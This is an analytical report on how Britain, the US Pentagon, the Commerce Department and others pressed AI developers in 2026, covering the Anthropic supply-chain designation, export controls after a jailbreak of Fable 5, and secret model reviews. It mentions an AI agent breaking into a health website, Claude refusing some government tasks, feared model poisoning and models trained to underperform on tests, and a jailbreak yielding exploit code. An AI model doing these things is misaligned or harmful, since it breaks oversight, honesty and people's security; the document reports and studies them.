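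Burnham asked AISI to publish the letter, turning private advice into public pressure on developers. He also created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and offered AISI's expertise to other countries. The Prime Minister's Office said the Budget had provided another £500 million for AI-powered cyber defence, frontier AI testing, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, but didn't say how much of it AISI would get. The announcement didn't include a legal right to test models.

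The Associated Press reported that, on the day the letter came out, Amodei said Anthropic would delay the next stage of developing its latest model by six weeks to make it safer. Burnham had spoken to him two days earlier, but there is no public evidence that he asked for a delay. A company would probably need more than a weekend to plan one.

### Is AISI's expertise leverage?

AISI provides developers with skilled attackers, some with backgrounds in intelligence, who report flaws instead of exploiting them. It has also tested the systems that companies use to monitor their own models. Developers can cite AISI's testing in a system card to show that somebody outside the company has examined the model. Because AISI also tests rival companies' models, it can notice problems that one company's staff might miss.

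In Emerson's terms, AISI's testing gives Britain power over a developer only if the developer would find that testing hard to replace. Companies can use their own red teams, hire private evaluators or work with CAISI. Transformer's comparison suggests that some of these substitutes would find fewer flaws than AISI does, but a company could still release its model without AISI's testing.

AISI also can't credibly threaten to stop testing, because Britain would then know less about dangerous models. It could publish embarrassing results about models that are already public, but a developer might respond by withholding the next one. AISI doesn't present itself as an enforcer. On the day Narayan announced that access had returned, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) stated that the institute was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers".

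The events of September suggest that expertise helps AISI when a company is free to cooperate, but can't overcome an objection from the company's home government. The minister who credited AISI's access to developers' respect was at best partly right, because AISI was no less expert in September. Its skills may still matter to American officials, though, because AISI and CAISI have an agreement to share research and testing, and they tested Kimi K3 together. Keeping new American models from AISI would therefore deprive those officials of a useful second opinion, which may have made it easier for the White House to change course.

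Some people want Britain to rely less on goodwill. Stuart Harvey, who runs a data company, argued in ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that transparency should be a condition of operating in the country. Byrne's committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill and a separate regulator with legal powers, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. AISI could then provide technical advice while the regulator issued orders. This would help if a developer was reluctant to cooperate, but much less in a case like Mythos 5.1. If the American government forbade a company to share a model, the company would have to break either British or American rules, and the American government could do it far more harm.

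## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military use

In early 2026 the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, pressed Anthropic to drop two limits on how the military could use its Claude models. Anthropic refused, and the department designated it a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defence work. The Pentagon relied on Claude as a customer, but it was also part of the government of Anthropic's home country, so it could threaten much more than the loss of a contract.

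The fullest account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Judge Rita Lin drew on emails, government memos and sworn statements. Many of the statements came from Anthropic's staff, but the government did not dispute most of them.

### What the Pentagon used Claude for

The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) quotes appeals judges who wrote that the department began using Claude in 2024 "in connection with various military operations". In March 2025, the department got Claude Gov, a version for national security users, through Anthropic's partner companies. That July, it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

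By January 2026, Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for analysing foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which broadly means using weapons that choose and kill targets without human control.

Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these two prohibitions. It couldn't see what the military typed into Claude Gov, and it couldn't change the model or switch it off once the department had installed it. If the military had broken the terms, the company would probably have found out only through a leak or from a contractor who mentioned it.

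The Pentagon had worked with these limits for about two years without calling them a security problem. It vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving the company a Top Secret clearance, and Lin found no documented supply-chain concern before March 2026.

Replacing Claude was possible but slow. On 5 March 2026 the department's chief information officer gave staff 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. Removal was apparently still under way in late September, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), although a court order had by then made it less urgent. Some users could switch more easily, including one of Anthropic's partners, which moved to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The public record doesn't show how much worse the alternatives were for military work, but Pete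 Hegseth, the Defense Secretary, told Anthropic in February that Claude had "exquisite capabilities".

### From private emails to an ultimatum

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the prohibitions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

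Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, then negotiated by email from 4 December to 4 March, exchanging draft contract wording. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't safe for either use. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it wanted to. Lin described these private talks as consistently respectful.

On 9 January Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. This probably left Michael little room to compromise, because an exception for Anthropic would have broken the new rule and encouraged other suppliers to ask for one.

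The dispute became public during January and February, and it isn't clear who made it public. Amodei published a long essay in January that called for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and he discussed the subject with the New York Times on 12 February. News reports described both sides' positions in the talks, citing unnamed "people familiar with the matter" who could have worked for either side. The reports quoted Hegseth saying the department wouldn't use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". Amodei and Michael both mentioned the "noise" in their emails.

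Hegseth met Amodei and his colleagues on 24 February. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, described the meeting in a sworn statement that the government hasn't disputed. Hegseth called the company's concerns understandable but said many other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses.

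Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the department, anyone affiliated with it, or any other agency. Alternatively, he might get Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defence. As Lin pointed out, using the Act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with calling it a threat.

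Amodei said on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" accept the terms. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Defense Department. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

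The department wrote down its reasons afterwards. On 2 March, Michael finished a four-page risk assessment that called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received the letter on 4 March. That morning, Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the latest contract draft.

### Who should decide what the military does with AI?

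The Pentagon's best argument is that military decisions should be under democratic control. Voters choose the president, Congress makes the laws on war and surveillance, and courts enforce them, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is unelected. According to MeriTalk, acting Attorney General Todd Blanche argued that the military needs full access to any model inside its sensitive systems, and that authority over operations belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company".

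The Pentagon also argued on practical grounds that officers need to know before an operation that their tools will work, and can't easily plan around each supplier's own rules. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him on 4 December that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to its limits. A commander facing incoming missiles couldn't wait for that. This is Michael's account, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage limits.

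The department denied wanting to do either thing that Anthropic prohibited. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the department didn't want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD. If so, the limits might have had little effect on what the military did. But it would have had to accept a company's view of what counts as mass surveillance, or how much human involvement is enough.

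Anthropic's best argument is that it knows how its models fail. Amodei wrote to Michael that the proposed limits came from this knowledge, "not second-guessing" the department's expertise in running operations. An error by an autonomous weapon can kill the wrong people, so a company that expects its product to make such errors has a good reason not to sell it for that purpose.

On surveillance, Anthropic argued that a promise to obey the law wasn't enough, because legislators hadn't written it with AI in mind. For example, an agency might lawfully hold scattered records about millions of people but lack the staff to combine them. With a capable model, it could build a profile of each person without any change in the law.

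Amodei also accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. Michael's evidence that it had was second-hand. He told the court that an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation while talking to a software supplier. The record doesn't show what worried the executive, and Amodei had told the department before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

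The Pentagon's argument gives it a good reason to buy from another supplier, but a much weaker reason to punish one that openly states what it won't sell and offers to help the Pentagon switch. One company's refusal also isn't much of a veto if others will sell a similar product. The Pentagon would have had a stronger complaint if every developer with a good enough model had insisted on the same limits.

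### What rivals agreed to

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and included the principle that humans are responsible for the use of force. But the wording OpenAI published allowed the department to use its models for "all lawful purposes". It barred the models from directing autonomous weapons only where law or department policy already required human control. In March the two sides added wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. xAI had reportedly accepted all lawful uses for classified work earlier in the week of OpenAI's deal.

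OpenAI's limits resemble Anthropic's, but its limit on weapons is weaker because it prohibits only what law and policy already prohibited. OpenAI said the agreement refers to those rules "as they exist today", so the department couldn't loosen the limit by changing its policy later. OpenAI also said it would keep its own technical safeguards. Amodei dismissed these as "safety theater" in an internal memo that The Information published, though he was not a neutral judge of a competitor that had just replaced his company.

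In March, a group of OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### What the courts decided

Anthropic filed challenges in two courts on 9 March because the department had relied on two laws. In San Francisco it challenged Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement, and the designation under section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, which covers the armed forces. In Washington it asked the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit to overturn a separate designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

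Lin, who was hearing the San Francisco case, temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims without a trial, because the important facts were undisputed. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for constitutionally protected speech and had given it no chance to respond before punishing it.

Lin also found that Anthropic didn't fit section 3252, which covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The government had first warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. By August it had dropped that claim and argued instead that the company might secretly poison a future model. Lin saw no evidence for this beyond the department's loss of trust. She left the department free to choose another supplier.

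The Washington judges were more sympathetic to the Pentagon. On 8 April they refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act. The Clearinghouse quotes them weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in how the department obtains "vital AI technology" during a war. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one.

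Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block uses the department considered authorised. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but thought the 2018 Act depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", ETV Bharat reported. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), they relied on Anthropic's control over training and its theoretical ability to supply updates. They also cited cases in which Claude had refused government tasks.

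Claude's refusals are weak evidence of sabotage. In the best-known case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial Claude, which rejected some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented from the appeals court's ruling, and Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her view that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

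On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, 2026). No decision on the request is known as of early December.

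| Measure | What it did | Latest known position, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order | Told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology | Lin ruled that agencies could not carry it out |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors | Barred military contractors from any business with Anthropic | Lin ruled it unlawful, and the government conceded that no statute supported it |
| Designation under section 3252 | Excluded Anthropic from supplying national security systems | Lin ruled it unlawful |
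| Designation under the 2018 Act | Lets the department remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work | In force, with Anthropic's request for a rehearing pending |

The Pentagon has kept the narrowest version of the restrictions Hegseth announced in February. Contractors can still use Claude in work for customers other than the Pentagon, and other federal agencies can still buy it.

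### Did dependence restrain the Pentagon?

The Pentagon's dependence on Claude affected the timing of its break with Anthropic but didn't prevent it. Trump and Hegseth both allowed six months to replace Claude while calling Anthropic a danger to American troops. Trump also threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it didn't help during the phase-out.

The government remained interested in Anthropic's models after the designation. On 17 April, ten days after the company announced its plan to use Mythos for cyber defence, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on the model. Lin cited news reports from around then that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, was starting to use it.

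In Emerson's account of power, a customer that badly needs a supplier is in a weak position. The American government's legal powers could partly offset this weakness. Under the Defense Production Act, the more essential Claude was, the stronger the government's case for compelling Anthropic to provide it. Hegseth threatened to use the Act but didn't do so. Britain or Canada couldn't have made that threat against an American company.

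The government could also threaten Anthropic's revenue from other customers. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, but Anthropic estimated that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred businesses told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. Anthropic gave the revenue estimate while asking a court for protection, but the government didn't rebut it.

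Designating a company a supply chain risk puts much more pressure on it than cancelling its contract, because other companies that want defence work may stop using its products to avoid trouble, even if the rules don't require them to. The Justice Department later accepted in court that contractors could use Claude outside their Pentagon work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. By then Hegseth had publicly told them they could not, and some had begun looking for alternatives.

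### Did other suppliers make coercion cheaper?

Other suppliers made it easier for the Pentagon to do without Claude. Hegseth mentioned them when he issued the ultimatum, and OpenAI's deal gave him a replacement almost immediately. But with willing replacements and an offer of help from Anthropic, the department could also have let the relationship end quietly. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, pointed out that the department chose a rarely used statute over ordinary procurement channels.

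The department said that ordinary procurement powers wouldn't deal with Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. Lin noted that Michael's assessment didn't mention this problem and that existing rules seemed able to handle it. She concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of the company.

If she was right, the other suppliers also made punishing Anthropic more useful, because each could see that it might lose far more than a Pentagon contract if it insisted on a firm limit. Trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment.

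It is unclear whether making an example of Anthropic worked. OpenAI accepted a broader clause than Anthropic would, but it still asked for and got some limits. Days earlier, Hegseth had said that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns. OpenAI may also have accepted the clause because it wanted the business, or because Hegseth's January rule required one.

Anthropic itself kept both limits despite the coercion, and the Pentagon lost full use of a model that its Secretary had praised.

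### Did publicity harden positions or protect Anthropic?

Publicity probably made the Pentagon more hostile. Michael complained in his assessment that Anthropic had behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press" and listed this among the reasons for the higher risk. Lin found no mention of a supply-chain risk until after the talks became public.

Amodei's statement of 26 February probably mattered less than the earlier coverage. Two days before it, in a private meeting, Hegseth had threatened nearly the same measures if Anthropic refused his terms. The government argued that it would have acted the same way if the company had refused without saying so publicly. Lin rejected this, partly because the Pentagon had worked under the limits for two years. But Hegseth's January rule had already made some clash likely.

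Publicity helped Anthropic after its break with the Pentagon. Its strongest claim in the San Francisco case was that the government had punished it for speaking out, which would have been hard to prove if it had only refused a clause by email. Trump and Hegseth supplied much of the evidence by attacking the company's politics and "arrogance" on social media. Anthropic would have found it much harder to challenge a quiet decision not to renew the agreement.

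Publicity also brought Anthropic allies with no stake in its sales. In October, former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians urged the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026).

The ban on Pentagon work was still in place in December, and the D.C. Circuit judges rejected the free speech argument that had succeeded in San Francisco. Anthropic could afford to keep fighting because most of its revenue came from elsewhere. A small developer that sold mainly to defence contractors would probably have had to accept the Pentagon's terms, even with strong public support.

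## Export licences and confidential model reviews in the United States

Three months after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk for keeping limits on its models, other American officials pressed the company to strengthen its safeguards. When phone calls failed, the Commerce Department used export law to force Anthropic's two strongest models off the market. The models returned after less than three weeks of talks. American developers have since negotiated their releases knowing that the government could force their models off the market too.

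### Testing by agreement

Before June 2026, the government relied mostly on developers' goodwill to see unreleased models. In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, signed memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced that the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release. The institute would also study the models' risks with the companies and suggest safety improvements, working closely with Britain's AISI.

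CAISI made similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, developers may give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none, so that testers can measure the models' full abilities. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that CAISI also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to match the Trump administration's AI policy.

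Like AISI, CAISI has no known power over a release under these agreements. It also has little money for the job. In July, Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* put its operating budget at $15 million; the Associated Press later gave a somewhat lower figure. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, thought CAISI needed $84 million a year to do the work assigned to it in Trump's AI plan.

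On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order calling for voluntary reviews of the strongest models. The order disclaimed any authority to create licensing requirements for AI models, as Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* pointed out. Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement under export law.

### The weakness in Fable 5

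Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners for defensive cyber work. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers meant to block dangerous hacking help. American and British testers had both reviewed it before release, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that Anthropic said the US government had explicitly approved the release.

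Relations between US officials and Anthropic were already poor. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations that would get access to Mythos, many of them abroad, and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. They suspected one of the added organisations, a South Korean telecommunications company, of links to China. Press reports named the company as SK Telecom, which said the suspicion had no basis. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was urging emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. The weakness in Fable 5 may therefore have given officials a reason to impose controls that some of them already wanted.

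Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found the weakness. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary. Sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models.

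### How the models went offline

The next day, officials told Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the models. Anthropic replied that the bypass was simple and that people could do the same with other models. The two sides describe these calls differently. A source familiar with Anthropic said the company got a 90-minute deadline and no earlier warning. Officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking for cooperation, and David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, said that Amodei refused, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Both accounts could be honest, since an official who thinks a danger is proven may hear a long argument about its seriousness as a refusal.

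Just after 5 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before supplying either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located" (quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, 2026). American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the requirement covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. Because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, it had switched both models off for everyone by 10 p.m.

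Lutnick may have wanted the letter to take the models offline. A US official told Axios that Amodei phoned Lutnick that night, after realising the letter would have this effect, and that Lutnick said this was the goal (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026). If the official's account is right, the US government had accepted from the start that American users would lose access, which weakens Ciaran Martin's hope that it would hesitate next time.

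Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a notice telling one company that it needs a licence. Such letters are quick to issue. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that they don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. S&P Global (2026) reported that Lutnick's letter went through no interagency review.

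The letter's legal basis was doubtful. Commerce had published three opinions since 2009 suggesting that remote use of cloud software was not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, a sign that some legislators thought it lacked that power. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued to have the directive cancelled.

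These doubts probably did little to weaken Anthropic's reasons to negotiate. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and it couldn't sell its best models while a court considered the case. A government can get a lot by threatening action that a court might later reject, if the company would suffer badly in the meantime.

### Tom Brown and the technical talks

Senior Anthropic engineers reached Washington by Sunday 14 June. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, spoke several times that weekend with Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The first round of talks had ended without agreement by Tuesday.

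As the discussions became more technical, Brown and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, took on more of the work. One source told Axios that Brown could go through the models' behaviour under stress line by line with government specialists. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that Amodei took a hands-off role, which reduced friction. Axios's source denied that Amodei had ever stepped aside.

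Putting Brown forward was probably sensible. Officials were angry with Anthropic's leaders, and the Pentagon dispute was still in the courts. Brown could discuss what a classifier blocked without first settling who had behaved badly on 12 June.

Officials reportedly began by demanding safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many experts think this is impossible for any current model, and Anthropic agreed. The government eventually accepted less, but it didn't accept Anthropic's first offer. According to the US official, the company wanted to prove that it had already solved the problem, but CAISI and the NSA told it that its changes weren't good enough. Anthropic made more changes, and the agency heads gradually approved them. If true, this account is good evidence that the government influenced the safeguards, but it comes from one unnamed person on the government's side.

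### The terms on which the models returned

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5, without a licence, to organisations listed in an annex to his letter. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again to users worldwide the next day.

Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). When the classifier blocks a request, a weaker model answers instead. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before, which inconveniences ordinary programmers.

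According to DW, Lutnick's letter of 30 June recorded three promises by Anthropic: to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. These are about as vague as the promises in Britain's memoranda. But Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement, which Anthropic had just been under, should the company "fail to adhere to its commitments". The White House accord of September has no known penalty.

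Anthropic published a longer list of its own. It offered government testers expanded early access to important new models and their safeguards, help from its staff, and quick notice of serious jailbreaks (techniques for getting around safeguards). It also offered significant computing power for government testing and research, which would help an underfunded CAISI but make its testers more dependent on a company they examine. Anthropic said the list mixed existing work with new proposals but did not say which were which, so it is hard to tell how much the government gained.

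The company also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale has four criteria:

1. How much the jailbreak adds to what people can already do with existing tools.
2. How many kinds of attack it works for.
3. How little effort it takes to turn it into a real attack.
4. How easily somebody could find it.

Officials and Anthropic had no such scale on 12 June, and a source told Axios that with one they might have avoided export controls.

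### Users outside the United States

Allied governments and companies lost access to the models on 12 June and had no part in the talks that restored it. British testers had reviewed Fable 5, but this gave Britain no say in whether British people could keep using it. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the directive at first had no exception for allies, and that businesses that had built the models into their work had to stop in the middle of tasks. More than a hundred security researchers objected that the ban was hampering legitimate defensive research, according to Cyber Security News (2026).

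Emmanuel Macron, the French president, warned that European governments couldn't build on models that might be switched off overnight. He could raise this in person because Trump, Bessent, Lutnick and Amodei all attended the G7 summit in France that week. Allies there called for global cooperation on safety standards, but the technical talks took place in Washington between American officials and an American company.

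The terms of the return also favoured American organisations. Those that got Mythos 5 back on 26 June were all in the United States. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on access to Mythos 5 for its foreign partners, and no date had been made public. A London bank could therefore use only Fable 5, which blocks many cyber defence requests, while an approved American bank could use Mythos 5, which blocks fewer.

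The directive also made another American policy harder to carry out. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) noted that the administration had been promoting packages of American AI to allies since July 2025. Buyers now had a reason to doubt that the models would remain available. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argued that such volatility in US policy undercut global safety and governance. To avoid another shutdown, a foreign government may choose a less safe model that the US government cannot withdraw.

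### How OpenAI's next model got through

Before fully releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI previewed its capabilities to the government. At the government's request, it gave the model first to a small group of partners, approved by officials, on 26 June. OpenAI had daily technical discussions with officials but couldn't see what Anthropic was discussing with them. OpenAI released the model widely in July, and Altman called the process "very productive". The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release.

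After the letter to Anthropic, American developers had good reason to treat the process as more than voluntary. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the route in the executive order.

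### The unpublished rules

The executive order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to design a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify. A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that a May draft allowed 90 days and that some people in the industry pushed for 14, so companies also had some success in bargaining with the government.

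On 4 August the White House presented the finished framework to the leading developers, who agreed to it. The administration said it wouldn't publish the framework. Nolan pieced together the main terms from unnamed sources and other press reports. The framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a risk to national security, but a person familiar with the briefing said that officials hadn't clearly defined either condition. Under the framework, developers should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch.

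During the review, the model sits in a high-security environment that logs who uses it, and the developer's own staff may have only limited access. If this is right, the reviews could restrict some internal use of unreleased models, which most rules do not cover. They would not stop a company from using a model for months before submitting it. The reviews can also delay foreign testers, as AISI found in September when the White House wanted American tests to come first.

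### Should the rules be secret?

Officials have good reasons to keep parts of a review confidential. Publishing the details of a jailbreak would help attackers until the developer fixed it. A developer that knew the questions in a classified test could train its model to do badly on them and avoid a review. Private talks can also move quickly, and a company will be more candid about a weakness if its rivals and customers won't hear about it.

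These are reasons to protect test questions, unfixed flaws and details of unreleased products, but they don't justify hiding who runs a review, how long it can last or how a company can challenge the result. Whether to publish the threshold for coverage is a harder question, because it might reveal which kinds of attack worry American officials most. But officials could at least tell a developer privately whether its next model is likely to be above the threshold.

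Smaller developers and those that release open-weight models are unhappy with the current arrangement. The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, which would spare some of these companies a review. But they fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval, and some don't know whether they could submit a model voluntarily. The omission is also odd on security grounds, because some of the models that most worry US officials are open-weight releases from China.

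Critics of the secrecy disagree about what should replace it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants stronger AI rules, complained that a rulebook known only to tech companies "doesn't work". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier models publicly and has co-sponsored a bipartisan bill to put a civilian-led system into law.

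The administration is not known to have replied publicly to the smaller developers. The closest it has come is its general position that reviews are voluntary and that the government doesn't approve releases. Kessler had also told the House committee that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security", but neither statement clarifies whether the rules apply to a small company.

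### Did safety improve?

The June episode is one of the best-documented cases of a government changing a developer's safeguards. The government made a clear demand, and Anthropic then trained a new classifier. Anthropic would probably have fixed the bypass in some way after Amazon reported it. But it thought the withdrawal was unjustified and the behaviour low-risk, so it is unlikely to have made the same changes as quickly without the directive. The private request alone had failed on 12 June.

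It is less clear that the change made anyone safer. Anthropic tested other models and found that several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. A hacker who lost access to Fable 5 could therefore have got the same help elsewhere, while defenders lost a better tool for nearly three weeks. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but outside cybersecurity experts made a similar point in an open letter.

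The government said it had done its own tests, but it hasn't published them. It could reasonably argue that a gap in Fable 5's safeguards was more worrying than the same gap in a weaker model, because a better jailbreak might have unlocked hacking abilities that weaker models lack. Anthropic said that Amazon's technique hadn't unlocked any of those abilities, and that nobody had yet found a jailbreak that unlocked a whole class of harmful behaviour.

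The new classifier's 99 percent success rate applies to only one known technique. A better test would give independent attackers equal time with the old and new safeguards and count how often they got help that weaker models couldn't provide. It would also count how many legitimate defensive requests each version blocked. CAISI may already have much of this information, since it tested both versions. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, which suggests the improvement may have been small.

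Another test is whether officials treat a weakness the same way in different companies' models. If they were worried about the behaviour in Amazon's report, they should have asked the makers of the other models to block it too. There is no public evidence that they did. However, they asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first, so their concern about hacking wasn't confined to a company they distrusted.

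For the later reviews, the government could publish yearly counts of the flaws its testers found, the repairs developers made, and the releases delayed for repairs. These counts would not help an attacker. Little has been published so far, and none of the system cards that Transformer compared credited CAISI with finding a vulnerability. If CAISI found nothing in GPT-5.6, OpenAI may have gained little from the review except permission to release the model.

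## What governments did after incidents in Australia and Canada

When Australia and Canada confronted OpenAI in 2026, neither could take a model off the market with one letter, as the US Commerce Department could. In Australia, one of the company's AI agents had broken into a government health website. In Canada, the company had banned the ChatGPT account of a teenager who later killed eight people. Both governments complained that OpenAI had kept information from the authorities for too long. Australia was in private contact with OpenAI for about two weeks before its prime minister went public, while Canada began pressing the company privately and publicly on the same weekend.

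### The break-in at the Medicare portal

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance system. Researchers use its Statistics Reporting Service, a public website, to look up total spending on treatments and medicines. The best record of the break-in is nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled in parliament on 23 November 2026 after a senator asked for them. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges them into a timeline.

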